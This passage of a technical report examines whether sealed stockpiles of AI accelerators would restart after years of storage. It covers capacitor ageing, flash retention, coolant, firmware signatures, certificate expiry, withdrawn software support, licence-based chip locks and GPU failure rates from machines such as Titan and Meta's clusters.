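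This is easy with a loose capacitor but not with one inside a finished power supply. ZVEI recommends giving capacitors already on a board enough time to recover during testing. An operator restarting a stockpile would probably switch on the power supplies in batches, without a load, and wait some hours before connecting the servers.

Nippon Chemi-Con says its capacitors should be put into use within three years of production and stored at 5 to 35 °C and below 75 percent humidity. AIC tech, another manufacturer, also allows three years and says its capacitors can go straight to full voltage within that time. ZVEI advises against storing capacitors longer without a leakage test and re-forming. A four-year-old capacitor may therefore still be good, but it needs special treatment before use. Some long-life types have a limit of 15 years.

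Tests by a supplier suggest that ordinary capacitors can also last well beyond three years in storage. NIC Components' *Performance After Long Storage* (2009) reports that capacitors lost 2 to 4 percent of their capacitance in three or four years, with no change in leakage. After nine years in storage, ten capacitors ran under voltage at 105 °C for 2,000 hours, twice their rated life, without significant deterioration. However, even with no failures in a sample of ten, the true failure rate could be as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

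Shipping can damage capacitors more than ageing does. Some countries require imported goods to be fumigated, and Nippon Chemi-Con warns that methyl bromide, a gas used for this, can pass through cardboard or vinyl packaging and corrode the aluminium inside capacitors. Leaked electrolyte can corrode the circuit board, cause a short circuit or a fire, and destroy more expensive parts.

The accelerator module mostly uses capacitors without liquid electrolyte. ZVEI knows of no shelf-life limit for solid tantalum capacitors. Common ceramic types lose some capacitance over time, but the loss is reversible, and designers can allow for it. NIC Components tested solid aluminium capacitors in samples of ten and found no significant change after five years. It recommends keeping them in sealed moisture-barrier bags.

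Data-centre drives also have capacitors, which keep the drive running after a power failure long enough to move recently written data from ordinary memory to flash. Their storage life depends on whether they are wet or solid. *Datacenter NVMe SSD Specification* (Stenfort, Prewitt and colleagues, 2023), written by engineers from large buyers and makers of servers, requires the drive to measure the capacitors' remaining energy when it starts and, by default, every 15 minutes afterwards. If the energy is too low, the drive must report the fault, save whatever is still in memory and switch to a preset failure mode, such as refusing new data. A server that can still read its software from the drive may therefore keep working despite a weak capacitor.

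### Fans, thermal material and coolant

Racks with liquid cooling still need fans. In a GB200 NVL72, liquid cools the chips, but a fan in each tray cools the drives and network card (QCT, 2025). The usual problem in storage is that bearing lubricant can thicken or migrate, so the fan turns stiffly or not at all. Most fans would probably still work after ten years. A server that detects a dead fan may shut down to prevent damage, but a replacement costs tens of dollars, and technicians can replace some fans while the rack is running, according to Lenovo's *Installation guidelines*.

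A thermal interface material, usually a paste or soft pad, fills the tiny gaps between a chip and its heat sink or cold plate and carries heat across. In service, repeated heating and cooling can squeeze paste out. Storage nearly stops this, but oil can still separate from the paste, and the remaining material may harden. The chip would then start normally but overheat under load and slow down, so a short test might miss the fault. The material costs a few dollars, but replacing it means removing the heat sink or cold plate, which could damage the package beneath.

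Liquid cooling requires more preparation. The liquid flows through very narrow channels in copper plates on the chips and contains additives against corrosion and microbes. If it stands still for years, the additives lose their effect, and corrosion products or microbial growth can block the channels. Rubber seals also press less firmly against the metal after years of compression and may leak when the pressure returns.

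Manufacturers avoid part of this by shipping racks dry. Lenovo fills the cooling loop of its GB300 NVL72 with pressurised nitrogen and allows storage between −40 and 70 °C in that condition. With purified water in the loop, the minimum rises to 5 °C, because freezing water could burst the plates. The other permitted liquid, PG25, is water with about 25 percent propylene glycol, an antifreeze. Lenovo gives the lower limit for PG25 as both 10 °C and 14 °F (−10 °C). The second figure is more plausible for an antifreeze mixture.

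Lenovo's warranty for a water-cooled GB200 tray requires proper coolant quality. The company allows the tray to be shipped and stored at −40 to 60 °C, but a tray that is only powered off must stay between 5 and 45 °C. If inspectors switch racks off in place, the building would therefore need to stay above freezing unless someone drains the racks first. The service kit for the GB300 rack includes the equipment to drain the coolant and replace it with nitrogen. Custodians can then monitor the nitrogen pressure, which falls if a seal begins to leak.

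Technicians restarting a dry rack have to refill the loop, let out the air and check every connection before switching on the electronics. A leak at this stage could ruin accelerators that had survived storage. Equipment from a cold warehouse also needs time to warm up, since water can condense on cold metal. IBM's *Acclimation* advises leaving such equipment in its shipping bag for up to 48 hours.

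### How flash memory loses its charge

Flash memory keeps data without power by trapping electrons. Each cell is a transistor with an additional layer, surrounded by insulation, that can hold charge. The drive writes data by forcing electrons through a thin insulating oxide into this layer, which changes the voltage at which the transistor switches on. It reads the cell by finding that voltage. A cell needs four distinguishable charge levels to store two bits and eight to store three. With more levels, the gaps between them are smaller, so losing fewer electrons is enough to cause an error.

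Each cycle of writing and erasing damages the oxide. Intel (2012) describes two ways a damaged cell then loses charge. In detrapping, which has an activation energy of about 1.1 eV, electrons caught in oxide defects escape during storage. In the other, defects form a path through the oxide that lets electrons leak out of the storage layer. Its activation energy is only about 0.2 eV, so cool storage does little to slow it.

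Cooling a stored drive slows detrapping much more than it slows leakage. When fully worn, one of Intel's data-centre drives of that time could hold data at 40 °C for about three months before detrapping caused errors and about seven months before leakage did. By the Arrhenius equation, cooling the drive to 25 °C would delay the detrapping errors to 23 months but the leakage errors only to about 10. An owner who assumed that leakage slowed as much as detrapping would overestimate the drive's storage life by a factor of about two.

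Most current drives stack their cells in many layers and store charge in an insulator instead of a conductor. *Improving 3D NAND Flash Memory Lifetime by Tolerating Early Retention Loss* (2018) explains that a leakage path through the oxide does not empty such a cell, because electrons cannot flow freely through the insulator to reach it. But these cells lose some charge within seconds of writing, and the study found them more prone to retention loss overall than the older cells with conducting layers. Its measurements ran for up to 24 days at room temperature, which is too short to establish how much data a drive would lose in ten years.

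The small chips that hold boot code are much less vulnerable. A server has one or more for its main processors and management controller, and an accelerator module has its own. They usually contain NOR flash, which has larger cells that each store a single bit, and manufacturers commonly rate it to hold data for 20 years. The owner rewrites these chips only for occasional updates, so their oxide stays almost undamaged. A lost bit could still stop the module from starting, but a technician can rewrite the chip with a cheap programming device if someone has kept a correct copy of the firmware and the module accepts it.

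### What the JEDEC rules require

Alarming figures for drives generally come from a standard by JEDEC, the industry body for microelectronics standards. The current edition is JESD218C, *Solid-State Drive (SSD) Requirements and Endurance Test Method* (2025). *Endurance of NVMe, SAS, and SATA SSDs* (Hands, 2020) gives the conditions from the previous edition, and *how long will a powered off ssd retain it’s data?*, on the personal website inphobia, reports the same storage periods for the current one.

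| Class of drive | Conditions of use before storage | Required retention without power | Permitted data errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client (personal computers) | 40 °C, 8 hours a day | 1 year at 30 °C | At most 1 per 10<sup>15</sup> bits read |
| Enterprise (data centres) | 55 °C, 24 hours a day | 3 months at 40 °C | At most 1 per 10<sup>16</sup> bits read |

These are minimum periods for a drive that has already reached the manufacturer's limit for data written to it, so they do not mean that every drive will lose its data within months. Oracle's specification for a server drive, for example, lists three months of data retention at 40 °C "at end of rated endurance".

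In 2015, articles such as eTeknix's *SSDs Can Lose Data After a Week Without Power* spread a misreading of JEDEC data. *The Truth About SSD Data Retention* (Vättö, 2015) traced the one-week figure to a table in a JEDEC presentation. The figure applied to a client drive past its rated endurance that had been used at only 25 to 30 °C and then stored without power at 55 °C. Use at low temperatures makes retention worse because the oxide repairs itself more slowly when cool. JEDEC (2015) called the popular interpretation "erroneous". Vättö estimated that new drives with two-bit cells typically retain data for more than ten years.

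Intel's figures for one of its client drives show how much wear matters.

| Rated wear already used | Retention without power at 30 °C |
|---|---|
| 100 percent | 1 year |
| 36.5 percent | About 3.5 years |
| 7.5 percent | 8 to 9 years |
| Less than 1 percent | More than 25 years |

The drive had two-bit cells of the older design, so the exact periods don't apply to current drives. The website cited above also reports that a consumer drive kept all its data for eight years without power, but this is only one drive.

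For data-centre drives, the guarantee can be weaker than JEDEC's. Stenfort and colleagues require a worn drive to keep its data for only one month at 40 °C, although some drive models must keep it longer. They also require a new drive to be fully functional after at least five years on the shelf at 25 °C, which is more relevant to spares. Drives from AI servers will fall between these cases, depending on how often the servers saved copies of models during training. Each drive records how much of its rated wear it has used, so the owner can check this before powering it down.

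Server manufacturers nevertheless give cautious instructions. On a *PowerEdge* support page revised in September 2025, Dell recommends powering on drives that hold user data every two and a half months, for at least three weeks each time, so that they can refresh their charge. Following this advice would keep the drives running for at least a fifth of the time. For storage longer than three months, Dell recommends taking servers out of service and backing up their data, which would suit a sealed stockpile better.

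If only the stored files have errors, the owner can erase the drive and reinstall the software. IBM's *Potential for SSD data loss after extended shutdown* warns that the drive itself may also fail, because the behaviour of its flash cells can shift. A drive also keeps some of its own operating data in flash and may not start if that data is unreadable. Even then, the server needs only a new drive and a copy of its software, and it can often load the software over a network instead of from a drive.

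### Bare modules and complete racks

A bare accelerator module usually has no battery, fan, solid-state drive or wet capacitor. Its most perishable parts are probably its boot chip, connectors, solder and packaging materials. Passive Components, a trade website, rates connectors as highly sensitive to storage, in the same class as wet electrolytic capacitors. Modules stored in dry bags should therefore deteriorate slowly, but when one fails, the fault is more likely to be in something that a technician can't easily replace.

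A complete rack is likely to have many more faults than its accelerators alone when it is first switched on after storage. Suppose that a tray needs six cheap parts to start, and that each part has a 95 percent chance of working after ten years. Only 74 percent of trays would start, even if every accelerator were sound. Technicians with spare parts could then repair most of the others, so these faults would mainly delay the restart rather than permanently reduce the number of working trays.

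Repair depends on whether the right parts are still available. Coin cells come in standard sizes, but a fan, power supply or cooling hose may fit only one rack design. Nvidia publishes instructions for replacing components of its DGX GB200 system, but they are of little use if nobody makes the components any more. Owners can store fans, seals and unused drives as spares, although these age as well. Finding servers for bare modules is a larger problem. Storing the servers separately would mean storing all their perishable parts too, while building them later would require a manufacturer willing to revive an old design.

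The costs in the table are rough orders of magnitude and exclude labour unless stated. The lifespans of fans, thermal material and dry cooling loops are also estimates. For comparison, an H100 cost around $30,000 in mid-2025.

| Part | Storage life without power | Replacement cost | Effect on restart if it fails | On a bare module? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin cell | 8 to 15 years on a shelf; perhaps 5 in a server | About $1 | Wrong date and default settings; server usually starts | No |
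| Lithium-ion backup pack | Up to 6 years, with yearly recharging | Hundreds of dollars or more | Rack usually runs, without backup | No |
| Power supply with wet capacitors | 3 years without treatment; probably 10 or more with re-forming | Hundreds of dollars or more | Spare capacity covers a few failures; many stop the rack | No |
| Backup capacitors in a drive | Depends on type | A new drive | Drive may refuse new data | No |
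| Fan | Probably 10 years or more | Tens of dollars | Can stop a tray until replaced | No |
| Thermal interface material | Probably 10 years or more | A few dollars, plus skilled labour | Chip starts but slows down under load | Only under an attached heat sink |
| Coolant loop | Uncertain when full; probably 10 years or more when dry | Hundreds of dollars or more, plus labour | No start until filled and tested; a leak can destroy accelerators | No |
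| Worn solid-state drive | At least 1 to 3 months at 40 °C, often much longer | Hundreds of dollars or more | Needs new software or a new drive | No |
| Unused solid-state drive | At least 5 years at 25 °C | Hundreds of dollars or more | Needs another spare | No |
| Boot chip | About 20 years | A few dollars, plus a correct copy of the firmware | Server or module does not start until repaired | Yes |

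## Firmware, certificates and software support

An accelerator that comes out of storage in perfect condition can't compute anything until a series of programs has run. Some of this code is built into the chip permanently, some is stored in flash memory on the circuit boards, and the rest has to be loaded from a disk or a network. Some of it needs digital signatures that only the manufacturer can produce. Software problems could therefore make an intact stockpile harder to use, or even unusable.

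### From power-on to computation

The management controller starts first. It is a small separate computer on the server's main board, with its own firmware in flash memory. It controls the power and fans and lets operators supervise the server remotely. The main processors then run their start-up firmware, which follows a standard called UEFI and loads the operating system.

Each accelerator starts up by running instructions from its boot ROM, a read-only memory built into the silicon. These instructions load further firmware from the flash chip on the module and use a public key in the accelerator to check the firmware's digital signature, which shows that it is genuine and unaltered. Only the manufacturer has the private key needed to make a valid signature, and the accelerator does not run firmware that fails the check. An owner can therefore copy the firmware but can't write a new version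 that the accelerator will accept.

The operating system then loads the driver, the program through which all other software controls the accelerator. On recent Nvidia chips, the driver also supplies some signed firmware, which the accelerator loads each time the driver starts. CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips, runs on top of the driver and includes libraries of ready-made routines for tasks such as multiplying matrices. Researchers usually write their training programs in a framework such as PyTorch, which calls these libraries.

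Servers that join eight accelerators through Nvidia's NVSwitch chips also need a program called Fabric Manager to set up the links. CUDA does not start unless Fabric Manager is running, according to Nvidia's *CUDA Toolkit Release Notes* (2025), so the accelerators can sit idle even if all eight are in working order.

| Code | Where it is | Who can replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Boot ROM and public key | Fixed in the accelerator's silicon | Nobody |
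| Accelerator firmware | Flash on the module; partly supplied by the driver | Anyone with a copy that the manufacturer signed |
| Management controller and UEFI firmware | Flash on the server board | Anyone with a copy, which usually needs the server maker's signature |
| Operating system, driver, Fabric Manager, CUDA libraries | Disk or network | Anyone with a copy |
| Framework and training programs | Disk or network | Anyone with a copy; the owner can also rewrite them |

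### Damaged firmware

Boot chips may begin to lose their firmware after about 20 years in storage, which can stop intact hardware from starting. The CIH virus caused the same problem on 26 April 1999, when it overwrote the start-up firmware of many personal computers. They did not start until someone reprogrammed or replaced the flash chip.

Reprogramming an accelerator module requires a signed copy of its firmware. Many chips reject firmware older than the version they last ran, so that an attacker can't reinstall a version with a known flaw. The owner should therefore archive the version installed on each module. A boot ROM normally has no access to the date and checks only whether the signature is mathematically valid, so a file that passes today should also pass in twenty years. The owner needs the manufacturer only if no good copy survives or if a repair requires new firmware, for instance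 to make a substitute part work.

### Expired certificates and reset clocks

A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular organisation. It usually has an expiry date, and many certificates would expire during a long storage period. In 2026, three certificates that Microsoft had issued in 2011 expired within four months of each other. This tested the consequences on a large scale, because nearly every PC and server with ordinary Intel or AMD processors carried the certificates.

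The 2011 certificates belong to Secure Boot, which Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* (2025) describes. The UEFI firmware holds a list of accepted certificates and a list of banned software. It checks both lists before it runs a boot loader (the program that starts the operating system) or an option ROM (a small driver on an add-in card). Linux servers also depend on Microsoft, because it signs the first boot loader that Linux distributions use (Debian Wiki, 2026). Cisco says its servers use the 2011 certificates at every start.

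| Certificate | Expired | What it signs |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Corporation KEK CA 2011 | 24 June 2026 | Changes to the two lists |
| Microsoft UEFI CA 2011 | 27 June 2026 | Option ROMs and boot loaders from other companies, including those for Linux |
| Microsoft Windows Production PCA 2011 | 19 October 2026 | The Windows boot loader |

Computers without the replacement certificates continued to start. Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) predicted this in February and said that ordinary Windows updates would also continue. These computers no longer receive new versions of the Windows boot loader, additions to the banned list, or fixes for flaws in the early start-up process. *Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente* (Maldonado, 2026) describes the same outcome five days after the last expiry. On an event page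 by Poulsen (2026), a Microsoft engineer confirmed that existing signatures on option ROMs remain valid, so current video cards continue to work.

The UEFI standard does not expect firmware to enforce certificate expiry dates, although the Debian Wiki notes that faulty firmware may do so. Zaidi, in *No, your Secure Boot certificate is not expiring in June*, adds that firmware cannot reliably verify the clock at start-up. A server with a dead coin cell and the wrong date should therefore still pass the Secure Boot check.

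The change did cause trouble in the opposite direction, because some new computers accept only the certificates from 2023 and reject older software. Microsoft started signing Linux boot loaders with its new key only in October 2025, so any archived before then carry only the old signature. The old servers would accept them, but a server built in 2030 to house bare modules might not. The owner can normally add the old certificate to those the new server accepts, or run Secure Boot with their own keys. The replacement certificates expire in 2035 and 2038, so the same mismatch could recur for a stockpile sealed for decades.

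An expired certificate can disable hardware if the software enforces the expiry date. On 7 March 2018, Oculus Rift virtual-reality headsets stopped working around the world because a certificate in their PC software had expired. The expiry also blocked the normal update system, so owners had to install the repaired software by hand. Custodians of a stockpile could look for such dates by running the archived software on a spare server with its clock set ten or twenty years ahead.

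Certificates also protect connections to manufacturers' servers. According to Microsoft's *Prepare for Windows Update certificate rotation in 2027* (2026), some of the certificates that Windows computers use to reach its update service expire in May and June 2027. A computer under seal on those dates might start normally afterwards but be unable to download updates until someone installs new certificates from another source.

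### Withdrawn driver and library support

Nvidia will eventually drop the H100 from new software, as it has the V100, an accelerator launched in 2017. Nvidia's *Navigating GPU Architecture Support* distinguishes between the CUDA toolkit, which programmers use to build software, and the driver, which runs it. In August 2025, version 13.0 of the toolkit dropped the V100's generation, Volta, and the two before it, Pascal and Maxwell. Programmers can no longer use the newest toolkit to build programs for these chips, and the new libraries don't support them. Existing programs run as before, and Nvidia's *CUDA Toolkit 13.2 Update 2* confirms that programmers can still build new ones with the older 12.x toolkits.

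Other software has since dropped older Nvidia chips too. PyTorch's *Dropping Volta support from CUDA-12.8 binaries for release 2.11* explains that a newer version of cuDNN, Nvidia's library of neural-network routines, had already dropped Volta, so PyTorch could not update the library in its CUDA 12.8 builds without dropping the Volta-based V100. It kept an older build for CUDA 12.6 until PyTorch's *Notice* (2026) announced the end of that one as well. Kjeka's *Raising the baseline for the `nvptx64-nvidia-cuda` target* (2026) announced that from July 2026 the compiler for Rust, a general programming language, would no longer produce code for older Nvidia chips or drivers.

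| Date | Change | What stopped for the V100 | What still works |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | CUDA 13.0 | Building programs with the newest toolkit; new library versions | Existing programs; building with 12.x toolkits |
| October 2026 | PyTorch 2.15 | New ready-made PyTorch builds | Version 2.14 and earlier; building newer versions from source code |
| Mid-2028 | End of support for driver branch 580 | Security fixes and other driver updates | The installed driver |

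Changes in software support make the V100 less convenient to use and, after 2028, less secure, but not slower. PyTorch still test-compiles each new version against CUDA 12.6, which catches some faults for owners who build it themselves. When PyTorch released version 2.15 on 28 October 2026 (PyTorch, 2026), owners of nine-year-old V100s could still install the previous version in a few minutes.

Nvidia ended toolkit support for the three generations at the same time, about 11, 9 and 8 years after their launches. If it treats the H100's generation similarly, toolkit support would end between 2030 and 2033, and driver support perhaps three years later. An H100 sealed in 2026 for three to seven years might therefore return to service while Nvidia still supports it, or soon afterwards.

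An accelerator taken out of storage might need a newer driver. CUDA 12 programs need driver version 525 or later, and CUDA 13 programs need at least 580. An H100 server sealed in 2023 with version 525 could run the software of its time but not most programs built for CUDA 13. A newer driver would run both, because Nvidia's drivers remain compatible with older programs.

### Archiving a working software set

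Withdrawn support matters much less to an owner who has archived everything the machines need: signed firmware for every board, the operating system, driver, libraries, framework, source code and instructions. The archive would fit on a few ordinary drives, so keeping several copies costs almost nothing compared with the accelerators. Technicians could write the same disk image to thousands of servers in parallel. An owner without an archive might have to search for discontinued files and passwords during a crisis, which would delay the restart further.

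The archive should hold software versions that have already run together on the same hardware, since the newest version of each part may not work with the others. For example, according to Nvidia's notes for CUDA 13.2, Fabric Manager may fail to start on one version of SUSE Linux if the server also has a certain Nvidia networking package, because the package and the operating system both supply a module with the same name. The fix takes a few commands, but someone has to know them. A small test cluster kept outside the seals would let staff practise the whole restart.

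Bugs in archived software also remain unfixed. The same release notes describe a compiler bug, present since CUDA 12.8, that can make certain programs give wrong results. The last toolkit to support the V100 is 12.9, so owners who build new programs with it may never get a fix. Version 12.6, which PyTorch used for its last V100 builds, predates the bug.

A frozen archive also lacks newer methods. PyTorch 2.15 contains 3,117 commits, including a rewritten system for exchanging data between accelerators during training. Programmers might have to adapt training methods published during the storage period to older libraries. This takes skilled work, but the mathematics of a new method rarely depends on one version of CUDA.

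Researchers will publish flaws in the firmware while the accelerators are in storage, and attackers could use any that remain unpatched to steal a model or sabotage a training run. The management controller is especially sensitive because it can control a server even when the operating system is off. The risk would be greater for a government attempting a breakout, since its rivals would want to interfere, but it could reduce that risk by keeping the cluster off outside networks. Missing patches do not reduce the stockpile's computing capacity.

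Software ageing is a weak reason to regard a sealed stockpile as disabled. It can delay an unprepared owner, but a state that plans ahead can avoid most of the delay. A country that stores foreign accelerators can archive every existing version of their firmware, but new versions need the manufacturer's signing keys, so the country can't produce one if the manufacturer refuses to help or goes out of business. Today's accelerators rarely need new firmware, because they run on old versions without contacting the manufacturer. The country would depend on the manufacturer much more if the chips needed regular permission to run.

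### Chips that need a licence to run

Machines that require authorisation can be useless to someone who has them. In 2022, Russian troops took tractors and combine harvesters from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol, Ukraine, but could not use them because of a remote lock. Such a lock, or kill switch, works only if a signal reaches the machine, so it would not disable an accelerator that is off or has no outside connection.

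*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes offline licensing, in which a chip would perform operations only while it has a valid licence. The licence could be a short file that names a particular chip, states what the chip may do, and carries the issuer's signature. The chip would check the signature much as it checks its firmware. If no new licence arrived, the chip would stop operating. Koopmanschap and Barten found that three of eight treaty proposals include licensing of this kind and four include kill switches.

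Whether a licence lapses in storage depends on how the chip measures it. One design would count the chip's operations and stop it at a limit. A chip that is off performs no operations, so its remaining allowance would be the same after ten years. An H100 running at half its rated speed performs about 1.3 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP in 30 days. If 100,000 H100s each entered storage with that much left, their combined allowance would be about 130 times the draft treaty's limit for a training run. Inspectors would have to cancel the remaining allowance before sealing the chips.

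A licence with an expiry date would lapse automatically, but the chip would need a trustworthy clock, and a clock needs power. If the clock's battery died, the chip would have to treat the licence as expired. Otherwise, storage would extend the licence indefinitely. Another design would require a new licence after every loss of power. The chip would generate a new random number at start-up, and the issuer would include that number in the signed licence. The chip would then reject any licence issued before storage because its number would not match. This design seems best suited to a stockpile because it needs neither a running clock nor a count of past use.

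With such a lock, a party that broke the seals would need the issuer's permission to restart its chips, as well as electricity, servers and software. If one country controlled the signing key, it could restart its own chips while leaving everyone else's locked. If several countries had to sign each licence together, no country could restart its chips alone, but every stockpile would lose most of its value as a hedge. A government would be unlikely to accept that, because the other signatories might refuse just when it needed the chips.

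Existing accelerators, including V100s, A100s, H100s and the later Blackwell models, do not have these locks and run without a periodic licence. Nvidia's software for sharing an accelerator between virtual machines slows down if it can't obtain a licence, but ordinary training does not need that software. A licence requirement would therefore have to come with new chips or additional hardware.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discuss a secure processor that would sit beside an existing chip and control what that chip may do. They think engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. A protective enclosure could destroy the chip if it detected tampering. In long storage, an enclosure with active sensors would need its own power supply, and its batteries would need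 replacing long before the accelerator wore out.

It is also uncertain how long such a lock would hold against a government that has the chips. O'Gara and colleagues call for stronger protection against physical attacks, potentially including attacks by states, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough against well-funded governments. Until someone tests a design against that kind of attacker, the delay that a lapsed licence can add to breakout time will be unknown, and inspectors would still need seals and cameras to detect attempts to remove the lock.

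## How many stored accelerators would work again

When an owner reopens a stockpile, some accelerators will start at once. Others will first need a cheap repair, such as replacing a fan or rewriting the boot chip. The rest cannot be repaired, because the fault is inside the package or nobody can supply the part. The more repairs the owner can make, the larger the share that will work again, so anyone who gives a figure for that share has to list the repairs it includes.

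Suppose that faults in cheap parts keep 26 percent of trays from starting after ten years, as in the earlier example, and that 18 percent of the accelerators have died by then. If tray faults and accelerator deaths are independent, 61 percent of the accelerators work immediately and another 21 percent work after technicians repair their trays, for a total of 82 percent.

Some faulty hardware can be repaired without new parts by reseating it, which means pulling it out and plugging it in again. *From ASIC to Fleet* (2026), an account of the network cards in Meta's data centres, reports that reseating solved the problem in 63 percent of cases for Meta's own card and 39 percent for a supplier's. Poor contacts are likely after storage too, so a first count of dead modules would probably be too high.

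### Why failure rates in service do not apply to storage

Most failure data for accelerators comes from machines in use, and much of it counts interruptions rather than dead chips. A training run across thousands of GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of accelerator that Nvidia and AMD make) usually stops when one of them makes a serious error. *Leto* (2026), which presents a faster way to restart such runs, distinguishes failures after which the same hardware can continue from those that require a reset, repair or replacement. An error in HBM, for example, can end the program on a GPU but leave the GPU usable. *Leto* cites a study of 256 GPUs in which restarting the training software was enough after 73 percent of failures.

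The causes of failure also differ, because storage stops most of the wear described earlier but leaves chips more exposed to moisture. The failure rate in service is therefore probably too high an estimate for a stockpile kept in dry air, but the rate in a damp warehouse could be higher.

### The Titan supercomputer

The longest detailed record comes from Titan, a supercomputer that ran at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States from 2012 to 2019. It had 18,688 Nvidia K20X GPUs, one in each of the separate computers, or nodes, that made up the machine. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov and colleagues, 2020) covers more than 100,000 years of combined GPU service.

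Titan at first had one failure every seven days, compared with a projected one every day, according to Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues in *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan*. Even if every failure was permanent, that equals about 0.3 percent of the GPUs a year. Failures started to increase in July 2015, and at the peak Titan was losing an average of 12 nodes a day, a rate that would have affected 23 percent of the machine in a full year.

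The fault in Titan's GPUs was on the circuit board, not in the chip. *Learning from Five-year Resource-Utilization Data of Titan System* explains that the manufacturer had used a resistor without protection against sulphur. Silver sulphide formed on it and eventually broke the circuit. Even an idle GPU could fail this way, because current in the resistor was enough. Heat was a major factor, and GPUs near the top of a cabinet failed sooner and more often than those lower down. By July 2017, Oak Ridge had replaced 9,500 GPUs, choosing the ones most likely to fail according to Nvidia's model.

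*A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) covers 19,319 GPUs installed before 2016. Of these, 3,093 failed with memory errors and 1,127 lost their connection to the node's main processor. The other 15,099 had not failed when they left service. Few of the later GPUs failed, and Min and colleagues warn that pooling the two batches would be misleading because the causes of failure differed.

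The older batch had 4,220 failures, or about 4 percent a year over the whole machine's 100,000 GPU-years. This average is not typical of either the good years or the bad ones, and it is due more to one defective resistor than to any general tendency of GPUs to wear out.

### Failures in newer machines

Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days, 419 of them unexpected, and attributes about 78 percent of the unexpected ones to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Shilov, in *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, takes the 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and the 72 from their HBM and extrapolates to a year:

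(148 + 72) / 16,384 × 365 / 54 ≈ 9 percent

This rate counts every interruption as a dead GPU. If restarting the software fixed 73 percent of interruptions, as in the smaller study, the rate would fall to about 2.5 percent, and some of the GPUs still counted would need only a reset.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. The job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, and faults in the GPUs or their memory caused just under a third of them. With eight GPUs to a server, those faults caused about 3 interruptions per 100 GPUs a year. Even this rate overstates the number of bad machines, because one machine can cause several interruptions. Meta traced all 37 interruptions from corrupted numbers, for instance, to seven servers.

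HBM was the most common cause of interruptions in that job, with 155, and newer memory may be more prone to errors. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025) analysed two and a half years of error records from Delta, a research system with 1,168 Nvidia GPUs. Uncorrectable memory errors were 3.2 times as frequent per GPU on Delta's H100s as on its A100s. The H100s had 96 gigabytes of memory and the A100s had 40, which may explain much of the difference.

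Errors of this kind do not necessarily mean that the memory is wearing out. *Understanding GPU Memory Corruption at Extreme Scale* (Oles, Schmedding and colleagues, 2024) examines Summit, Titan's successor at Oak Ridge, which had 27,756 V100s with an earlier generation of HBM. It reports 295 uncorrectable errors between January 2020 and May 2022, on 112 GPUs, or 0.4 percent of those in the system. The number of errors per month did not rise.

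Failure rates can also fall as operators learn to use a new chip. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) reports that Meta cut the training-failure rate of its AMD MI350X accelerators to less than half its peak by resolving problems with memory errors and silent data corruption. But *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month in IBM's AI clusters, where many of the faults required repair by the supplier.

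Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026, *DumpsterCluster*) built a cluster of 128 V100 GPUs entirely from second-hand parts and ran it for a year. This is the machine most like a reopened stockpile. They recorded 58 incidents and replaced eight parts, only one of which was a GPU. Data centres typically retire such GPUs after about three years, so these had probably already been used for about that long. However, they had stress-tested the GPUs first and removed the weak ones. One failure among 128 GPUs is also consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 4 percent a year.

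The table converts these counts to annual rates. Only the last row counts GPUs that the operator had to replace.

| Machine | What the rate counts | Rate per GPU per year |
|---|---|---|
| Titan, early years | GPU failures, including temporary ones | 0.3 percent |
| Titan, at the peak | Nodes lost | 23 percent |
| Titan, whole life | Failures in the older batch | About 4 percent |
| Llama 3 cluster | Interruptions from GPUs and HBM | 9 percent |
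| Meta's 32,000-GPU job | Interruptions from GPUs and their memory | About 3 percent |
| Summit | GPUs with at least one uncorrectable memory error | 0.2 percent |
| Second-hand V100s | GPUs replaced | 0.8 percent |

### The claim that GPUs last one to three years

A much more pessimistic figure circulates in discussions of AI spending. In a 2024 article for the news site Tom's Hardware, Shilov reported that a data-centre GPU under normal AI workloads typically lasts one or two years, and three at most. The source is a Twitter post by an anonymous investor called Tech Fund, quoting an unnamed "GenAI principal architect" at Alphabet, Google's parent company. The site could not verify the architect's identity, but Shilov considers the claim plausible because the chips give off so much heat.

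In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke traced the quotation further and found that the screenshot resembled others that Tech Fund had attributed to Tegus, which pays industry insiders hundreds of dollars an hour to answer investors' questions. Goedecke accepts that the architect probably exists, but points out that such interviews reward people for sounding confident. The architect also qualified the claim with "I think" and gave no count of failed chips.

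Repetition has nevertheless given the claim authority. Kshirsagar (2025), in *Lifespan of AI Chips*, a post for a Princeton technology policy centre, says that technical analyses "have converged" on a life of one to three years. The post's evidence for physical wear comes from the same unnamed architect. Its other argument, that newer chips make old ones uneconomic, concerns obsolescence, which does not affect whether a stored chip will start.

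Goedecke's counter-evidence is stronger, though uneven. Google has said it runs eight-year-old TPUs at full utilisation, and in February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business said the company had never retired an A100 server. Both companies have an interest in making their hardware seem durable, and Amazon could have replaced individual GPUs inside those servers. The Titan data is more useful. Goedecke reads its charts as showing that over 95 percent of GPUs in the best-cooled part of each cabinet survived three years. After six years, survival there ranged from just over 60 percent to more than 90 percent, depending on position. Goedecke did not check in detail how the analysis treated GPUs that Oak Ridge had replaced before they failed.

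Even if the architect's estimate was right, it was for chips under constant heavy use. It would provide almost no evidence about chips that spend those years switched off.

### How GATE arrives at a loss of 30 percent a year

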